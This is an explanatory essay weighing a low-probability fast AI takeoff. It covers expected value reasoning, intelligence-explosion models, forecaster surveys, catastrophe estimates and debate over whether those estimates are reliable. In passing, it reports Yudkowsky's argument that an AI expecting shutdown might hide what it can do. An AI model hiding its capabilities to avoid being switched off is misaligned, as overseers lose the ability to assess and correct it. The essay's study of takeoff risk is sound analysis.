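# How much weight a low-probability fast AI takeoff deserves: expected value and small chances of catastrophe

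## The argument in brief and the ideas it rests on

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability across mental work to far beyond it within months or a few years, too fast for institutions to adapt. Some researchers and donors want governments and AI companies to prepare for one within the next ten years even if it is unlikely, because the harm could be enormous. Critics reply that preparing for unlikely futures takes money and attention away from present problems. The two camps disagree both about how likely a fast takeoff is and about how people should act on a small probability, and these two disagreements are easily confused.

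### Fast, slow and transformative

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether quickly or slowly. A fast takeoff would give courts, schools and parliaments much less time to adapt than a change of the same size spread over forty years.

Researchers measure takeoff speed in different ways, which causes confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, compares two measures. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom timed the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in almost every mental domain. He called a passage of decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used world economic output instead,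 and defined takeoff as slow if output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than today's. An eighteen-month passage from human level to far beyond it is moderate by Bostrom's measure and could be slow by Christiano's, but it still counts as fast here because few legislatures could adapt in that time.

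A fast takeoff can still be smooth. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which rises gradually from one millimetre to the next but is still steep overall.

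Speed matters because people must notice mistakes before they can correct them, and noticing takes time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Human brains and official procedures would not speed up along with the technology. The US drug regulator, for example, has to give 15 days' public notice of an advisory committee meeting, and it kept to its slow schedule during the COVID pandemic. Engineers in a slow takeoff can test systems slightly weaker than people and fix the failures they see, but in a fast one they need safety methods ready beforehand, with no trial run. Outsiders might not see a fast takeoff coming because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the acceleration could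 happen inside AI laboratories before the results reach the wider economy.

Magnus Vinding, a critic of the focus on fast scenarios, doubts in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that a fast takeoff raises the stakes, since bad values could also become locked in slowly, and efforts to prevent that may have better odds in a slower world. Speed and stakes are indeed separate. Short warning makes it more likely that a mistake goes uncorrected, which strengthens the case for advance work, but it may also make that work less likely to address the right problem, which weakens the case.

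### From Good to the takeoff dispute

The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good thought this first machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often leave out that condition, as Gizmodo noted.

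Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to replace Good's "unquestionably" with a question that has a numerical answer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrowed the quantity *k* from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*, about 1,200 times as fast.

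Yudkowsky asked what *k* is for an AI that works on improving AI. If it is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth through ordinary reinvestment, and people have some chance to react. An explosion requires *k* far above 1 and quick reinvestment, as when an AI rewrites its own software instead of waiting for someone to build a chip factory. He offered Fermi's pile as an illustration, not as evidence, and conceded that nobody understood AI well enough to do for it what Fermi had done for uranium.

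Yudkowsky argued for explosive takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change like that of the industrial revolution. Christiano took up the gradualist side in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds AI that is great at improving AI, somebody will build AI that is mediocre at it, and this mediocre AI will already be changing the world. Yudkowsky responds with an example from evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's account, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimp and from chimp to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so easy gains went unused, whereas AI companies are always looking for ways to make AI more useful and would find such gains early.

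That answers the argument from chimps well. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's other argument, that outsiders might not notice smooth progress even if it happens, because regulators delay moderately useful AI or because an AI that expects people to switch it off hides what it can do. Christiano, who argues for a gradual takeoff, still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three by his own demanding measure, and neither he nor Yudkowsky thinks the chance is negligible.

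Some people think a fast takeoff is impossible, or nearly so, mostly because of bottlenecks. Sarma and colleagues describe one view on which a decade or more might separate AI that can do all of research and development from superintelligence, because returns diminish or because hardware and data run short. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel, whose faster chips help to design still faster chips, but without causing runaway growth. The example isn't decisive, though, because human engineers were part of Intel's loop throughout, and the dispute is about what happens when they are no longer needed.

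### Expected value and the sprinkler

The case for preparing anyway runs on expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard formula for an act *A*, using "utility" for the value of an outcome:

EU(*A*) = Σ *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*o*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *U*(*o*) is how good each one is, and *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*o*) is how probable it is if one does *A*. The subscript matters most, because the probabilities depend on the act.

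Suppose a house has a 1-in-300 chance each year of a fire that does $300,000 of damage. The expected loss is $300,000 ÷ 300, or $1,000 a year. (The chance is about right for fires in general, though fires that expensive are rarer. *Home Structure Fires*, from the US National Fire Protection Association, puts the share of households reporting a fire at roughly one in 326 each year between 2012 and 2016.) A sprinkler system that halves the expected loss costs $600 a year. That is less than the $1,000 expected loss, but the system removes only $500 of it, so buying the system leaves the household $100 a year worse off on average.

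Small changes in the numbers can reverse the answer. The sprinkler is worth buying at $400 a year, or at $600 if it prevents 80 percent of the loss or if the chance of fire is 1 in 200. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems* (Butry, Brown and Fuller, 2007), a study for NIST, the US standards agency, used real figures and found that a system sharing the house's ordinary water pipes makes economic sense in new houses. Value also doesn't have to be measured in dollars. A family that a $300,000 loss would ruin may reasonably buy the sprinkler even if it costs more than it saves on average, because each dollar lost in a fire would matter more to them than each dollar spent on the sprinkler.

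Probability times stakes, the $1,000, shows how bad the danger is, but deciding whether a particular purchase is wise requires knowing how much it changes the result. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent, and a billion-dollar programme leaves it at 5 percent, the money has bought no safety, however terrible the catastrophe. If the programme lowers the chance to 4.9 percent, the benefit to weigh against the billion dollars is a risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts, arguing that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance tells us very little about whether any given action would shift it.

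### Five premises

With that correction made, the argument for giving a fast takeoff serious weight goes like this.

1. **The chance of a fast takeoff within ten years, with catastrophe after it, is not negligible.** Critics deny it, and some of the sceptics in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinion on AI risk, reason that progress is narrow and gradual and that general intelligence may need major new breakthroughs.
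2. **The harm would be vast, possibly the death of everyone.** Critics deny that great speed implies great harm, and Vinding, for one, expects growth to spread across many AI systems rather than hand power to a single one.
3. **Preparation lowers the probability of that harm.** Critics deny that anyone can usefully prepare for machines that nobody has built or understands.
4. **Preparation costs less than its expected benefit.** Critics deny it because some costs never appear in a budget, such as rules that favour big companies over small ones, or research that nobody dared to start.
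5. **Small probabilities count in proportion to their size, so a chance a tenth as large gets a tenth of the weight and never zero.** Critics deny that the rule holds for every probability, however tiny or vague, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to expected utility theory.

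The argument needs all five ideas. It should also use the probability that a fast takeoff happens and causes a catastrophe, rather than the probability of the takeoff alone. Even Yudkowsky wrote that a fast takeoff would not necessarily be bad, and that this depended on the AI's goals. If we multiply Christiano's one-in-three probability of a fast takeoff by an invented one-in-ten probability that it would lead to catastrophe, we get one in thirty.

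### How low is low?

People say "the probability is low" in the same way whether they mean one in ten, one in a thousand, or one in many billions. The table is based on a hypothetical catastrophe that kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, and a measure that removes one hundredth of its probability.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the measure |
|---|---|---|
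| One in ten | 800 million | 8 million |
| One in a thousand | 8 million | 80,000 |
| One in 80 billion | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Ordinary reasoning about insurance is enough to justify preparing for a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within a decade. A household with a 1-in-326 yearly chance of a reported fire has about a 3 percent chance over ten years, and people consider it reasonable to insure against that. The catastrophe would be about three times as likely. A one-in-a-thousand chance over a decade is well below the chance of fire, but the stakes are so much larger that preparing can still be justified, provided the measure really does remove the assumed hundredth of the risk and does not cost too much.

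A one-in-80-billion chance of catastrophe implies less than one expected death among people now alive, so the argument fails unless the stakes include much more, such as all the generations that might ever live. With stakes that large, it risks becoming a Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff dominates the calculation and recommends something absurd. The argument from a one-in-ten chance does not rely on this reasoning, so a critic who refutes the one-in-80-billion argument has not refuted it.

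The conclusion is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a fast takeoff deserves serious weight or that it deserves top priority. Serious weight means including it in plans and giving it some money and staff, in proportion to what they can achieve. Top priority means that the next dollar does more good there than anywhere else. In the sprinkler example, the sprinkler costs $400 a year and saves $500, so it is worth buying. But if the household has only $400 to spend, and a boiler repair at that price would save it $2,000, the boiler comes first. Showing that a fast takeoff deserves top priority requires comparing preparation with the best other use of the money (its opportunity cost), but the five premises compare it only with doing nothing.

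Taking a risk seriously doesn't require making it the top priority. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11, 2001, even if the likelihood looks low. The planners do this without dropping everything else. Vinding accepts that work on AI safety and AI governance is worth pursuing but objects to a strong focus on fast scenarios. He could therefore agree that these scenarios deserve serious weight and still deny that they should come first.

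## Estimating the chance of a fast takeoff and of catastrophe after it

A fast takeoff ends in catastrophe only if three things happen. AI has to take over most AI research, progress then has to speed up sharply, and the resulting AI has to kill a great many people or help someone else do so. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Nobody seems to have asked one group about all three steps. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this sequence but use different respondents and definitions, so a forecaster can easily multiply incompatible percentages.

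### How AI research could feed on itself

AI researchers write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train models. An AI that did all of this well could start the loop that Good imagined, with each AI designing a better one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, concentrates on software, meaning network designs, training methods, data, and the ordinary programs that let a model use tools. Software could improve especially quickly because improving it doesn't require building factories first. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today.

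More researchers don't guarantee runaway progress, because ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson use a simple economic model of technological progress to ask whether progress would run away. Models of this sort turn on a number that economists often call *r*: how many times software doubles in quality when the total amount of research ever done doubles. In symbols,

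*S* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *S* is the quality of the software and *R* is all the research so far. While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*, because software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of the same chips. A little calculus then shows that each doubling of *S* takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the doubling before it. Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

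| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | About 500 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 20 months |

The threshold of *r* = 1 is much like Yudkowsky's *k* = 1 in the uranium pile, except that below it progress slows rather than stops. But we can only estimate *r* from past research, which people did with a growing supply of chips. A modest error in *r* is enough to change the forecast from a fast takeoff to slowing progress.

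Even with a high *r*, the loop could stall, most obviously for lack of computing power. Researchers have to test new ideas, usually by training models, and if a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a thousandth of the computing power. If we assume, purely for illustration, that progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers when chips are fixed, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds progress up about 32 times. If every useful idea needs an enormous training run, the extra researchers add almost nothing. Believers in the loop can answer that clever researchers waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones, but that only eases the limit.

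Some delays have causes other than chips. A better training method has no effect until someone trains a new model with it, so each cycle of AI improving AI takes at least as long as training a model. Tasks that AI can't do also limit the overall pace. If AI does nine tenths of the research instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace, research as a whole goes at most ten times faster. So an AI that does most of AI research might speed it up only moderately, and a dramatic speed-up might not come until AI can do the last few tasks too.

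### Would automated research speed things up?

In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 people with experience of forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

The researchers measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. For example, training a model with twice the computing power, using a method that needs half as much for the same result, increases effective compute fourfold. The pace of progress would have tripled if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.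 Both groups doubted that the supply of computing power would speed up much. They thought a rapid speed-up was most likely in post-training, the further training that companies give a model after it learns to predict text. This fits Eth and Davidson's focus on software.

When the respondents were asked to assume that AI already beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5 percent. When they were asked to assume instead that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The answers to this last question come closest to the probability the chain requires, which is the chance of a sharp speed-up given that AI has taken over the research. People who expect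 the loop to work put that chance above one half.

The two groups were much further apart on what would happen next. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5 percent for every event and the experts' were above 18 percent. A gap remained even when they supposed that progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally thought that a tripling meant AI had reached general human ability, and expected this to transform energy use. The superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and expected people to intervene.

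The pilot had only 18 respondents, so one or two different people could have changed these medians a lot, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. Still, the pilot helps show where the disagreement lies, because two groups that nearly agree on the chance of acceleration can differ by a factor of 36 or more in their estimates of its consequences.

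### How much AI research AI already does

The pilot makes month-long projects worth watching, and METR's "time horizon" measure is relevant to them. METR times human experts on software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve.

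Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on METR's latest figures, that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The report does not give the success rate. If a working week is 40 hours and a working month is about 170, month-long tasks are slightly more than two doublings away, and models would reach them in seven or eight months on that trend.

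There are good reasons not to take the extrapolation literally. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has to guess how long a person would take. Cotra's twelve-hour figure had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The full title of METR's post on the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tasks also tend to have answers that a computer can check, while much research does not. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group where Hong works, and none of the models met the group's standard for its employees.

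The companies' figures also suggest rapid but uneven progress. Faisal reports that OpenAI's own data show the same weakness on open-ended work that calls for judgement. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speed-up in coding from AI rose from 1.25 times to about 4 times in the seven months to April 2026, though staff of an AI company may well overrate their own tools. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

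None of these numbers measures the speed-up in research as a whole. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it four times faster, the whole job goes only 1.6 times faster. AI has begun to speed up AI research, but a company can get a lot of help from it and still be far from tripling its pace of progress.

### What forecasters expect, and what they were answering

The larger surveys mostly cover how capable AI will be by some date rather than the loop. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took about eight hours, and only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted finished it, so they reweighted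 the economists by experience and region to match those they had invited.

Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it is a collaborator that can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days. All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

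On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0 percent chance, the moderate scenario 47.4 percent and the slow scenario 38.6 percent. Half of the economists put the rapid scenario between 7 and 20 percent. Superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent.

The rapid scenario describes a level of ability, not a takeoff. AI could reach that level steadily and then stall. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for American economic growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent a year. Christiano's *slow* takeoff, in which output doubles in four years, needs about 19 percent a year. Many of these economists were picturing machines that outdo people at most tasks and an economy growing about as fast as it did after the Second World War. That combination may not make sense, but it means that the 14 percent chance they gave the rapid scenario is not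 an estimate of the chance of a takeoff.

An older and higher figure for the rapid scenario comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The survey asked 339 experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for how AI had progressed. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported this as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, which is not quite what the question asked for.

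Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, calculated how much the difference could matter. In one example, a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and expects most panellists to recognise it if it comes but a fair number to think it has come even if it hasn't. The organisers score answers by squared error, so this forecaster's best answer is a share of about 35 percent. Under another common scoring rule, it would be 20 percent.

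Few respondents probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks plenty of others did the same, so nobody knows exactly what the 23 percent measures. The institute corrected the report, which now gives the figure as a share of panellists. Its researchers defended the design on the grounds that no one can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas a forecast of how many panellists will choose it can be checked in 2030. They also replied that the error has no large effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair for the report as a whole, but the error matters more to anyone who wants to use this particular number.

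The same problem affects the economists' 14 percent, though less severely, because Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. Suppose a respondent thinks the panel has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging whether progress was rapid, whether or not it was. If that respondent answers 14 percent, they must believe that rapid progress has only a 5 percent chance. For respondents who trusted the panel completely, or ignored it, 14 percent was their own estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

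Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have raised everyone's answers. METR's measurements since then have weakened this objection for software, but it remains more convincing for robots that load dishwashers in ordinary homes. One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists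 will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If AGI does arrive, the median expert put the chance of it arriving by 2039 at 25 percent, by 2050 at 50 percent and by 2065 at 75 percent. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

People often drop the "if it comes" condition. Multiplying by the chance that AGI comes at all gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 23 percent that experts on the same panel put on the rapid scenario, which covers physical as well as mental work and has a deadline of 2030. Part of the explanation is that a world can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two without fully matching it, while AGI has to meet every part of a strict definition. Averages also run higher than medians when a few respondents give very high answers. The 14 and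 23 percent figures look high as estimates of the chance that the rapid scenario happens exactly as described.

### Who thinks the chance is high

Some forecasters reject the premise that a fast takeoff is unlikely. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario described, an estimate they revised to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. They expect it somewhat later, because growth in computing power and research staff should slow.

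One forecaster at the project gives a 60 percent chance of a narrower milestone by January 2030, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. The project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as the technology allows, without government restrictions, so they are higher than forecasts of what will actually happen would be. But even after lowering the probability a lot to account for regulation, it would still be far above the economists' 14 percent.

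Leaders of the big AI companies are also in this camp. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. These leaders have products to sell and investors to please, but they also have the best access to unreleased models. The question of how to treat small probabilities hardly arises for anyone who shares their expectations.

### From rapid progress to catastrophe

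Surveys about the harm usually ask about global catastrophe, which LEAP defines as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Today that would be over 800 million deaths. In May and June 2026, panellists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI directly causes such a catastrophe if progress up to 2030 is slow, and the chance if it is rapid. The table gives the median expert's answers, and its last column multiplies the difference between them by the economists' 14 percent.

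| Catastrophe by | After rapid progress | After slow progress | Difference | Added risk at 14 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 0.08% | 0.92 points | 0.13 points |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 0.56 points |
| 2100 | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 1.12 points |

The possibility of rapid progress adds about 0.56 percentage points, or 1 in 180, to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. By 2030 it adds about 0.13 points, or 1 in 780. If moderate progress carried the same 1 percent risk as slow progress, the total risk by 2050 would be 1.56 percent. But moderate progress is presumably riskier because it is faster, which would make the total higher.

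Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause such an accident by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The possibility that early accidents lead to protective rules is the strongest reason to think the 5 percent estimate is too high. This reason is weaker for a fast takeoff than for slower progress, because warnings help only if there is time to act on them.

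The 0.56 points is a rough figure because it multiplies an average by a median and combines two groups' views: economists' on progress, from the winter of 2025 to 2026, and AI experts' on catastrophe, from the following summer. The economists who gave 14 percent might put the chance of catastrophe after rapid progress well below 5 percent, and the AI experts might put the chance of rapid progress above 14 percent. Using LEAP's own 23 percent would take both estimates from one panel and give 0.92 points, but it would bring in the flawed wording. If the economists' 14 percent reflects an actual belief of 5 percent, the result falls to 0.2 points.

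The figure also measures the wrong thing. It includes worlds where AI becomes extremely capable by 2030 without any takeoff, which makes it too high, but it leaves out takeoffs that begin in, say, 2033, well within the ten years that advocates worry about, which makes it too low. Speed also may not cause all of the 4-point difference. If companies race ahead with few rules, faster progress and more accidents are both likely, and slowing progress alone would not remove all of the extra danger.

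The illustrative one in thirty based on Christiano's forecast is about six times larger, and both numbers are far above one in 80 billion. Whether estimates this rough can support decisions is a separate question.

### How good the forecasters have been

Nearly all of LEAP's capability forecasts that can already be checked were too low. The most striking case is FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on it by 2030, and only 23 percent of the experts had a median forecast of 90 percent or more. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI reached 94 percent in September 2026.

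That same month OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. The median expert had given AI a 20.4 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030, and the median superforecaster 20.5 percent. One event can't show that these forecasts were wrong, since things with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five. LEAP's rules for judging the question also lowered the forecasts. A superforecaster explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. The question is therefore still formally open, and some forecasts may have depended as much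 on when the institute would accept a solution as on whether AI could help find one.

A December 2024 survey that Todd also cites is harder to excuse. Over a thousand published AI researchers took part, and their median guess for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was around 2054, which was about 28 years too late.

Forecasts of software ability were little better. In April and May 2026 the median LEAP expert predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the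 survey closed. This is weak evidence of a sudden jump because, as a reader of the results pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, and earlier models had between them already solved three of the five needed for 33 percent.

People who follow AI closely and expect it to arrive soon have done better. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the predictions that 421 such people made for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research tasks, but somewhat too optimistic about fixing real software bugs, where they forecast 88 percent and the result was 80.9. But even they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, predicting that about 2 percent of Americans would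 name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

Todd, who made some of the same errors as a LEAP panellist and scores them in public, notes that most forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on output or employment by now. Todd also finds that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

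This record is a reason to raise the economists' 14 percent. At 30 percent, the added risk by 2050 would be 1.2 percentage points, and at 50 percent it would be 2. LEAP's panellists have moved in this direction. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of superforecasters who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, grew. That became their most common answer, replacing the more modest "technology of the decade".

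However, nobody has scored the accuracy of forecasts of how much rapid progress would add to the risk of catastrophe. Forecasters who underestimate AI's mathematical ability may also be underestimating its dangers, or they may be overestimating them, as others overestimated the growth of public alarm. If rapid progress raises the risk by 2050 by 2 percentage points more than slow progress does, instead of 4, then doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent leaves the added risk unchanged at 0.56 points.

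## Whether such estimates are reliable enough to act on

Some critics think governments should ignore figures like that 0.56, however careful the calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Most of their argument applies equally to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of us. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies, but object when a government relies on them to justify burdensome rules, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can download. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch expressed as a percentage doesn't count as one.

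### Data, theory and track records

People usually justify a probability by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for cars a different choice might change the answer by 20 percent or so, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what we most need to know.

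Theory can sometimes help estimate the risk of something that has never happened, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity. Astronomers know from thousands of small impacts how much rarer bigger ones are, and they can extend the pattern to the largest. They can also calculate, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Asteroid impacts depend only on physics, but the danger from AI depends on what researchers discover and how governments respond, and nobody has a trusted model of either.

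That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more.

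Trusting the forecaster with the best record doesn't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1 percent. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exaggeration is rare and has almost no effect on the score when it occurs. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

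If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to events that are really one in a million, someone who looked only at the 1 percent forecasts would quickly notice, so the conclusion that nobody can detect this fault goes too far. Among a thousand such events, about ten should have happened if 1 percent were right, and almost certainly none will have. But this check needs a kind of rare event that comes up by the thousand, so it can't be used for forecasts of extinction.

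The tournament's early results support the two critics on their main point. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, forecasters' accuracy on them did not correlate with how dangerous they thought the long-run future was. The results give less support to the critics' view that anyone who does use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the AI experts had given 24.6 percent.

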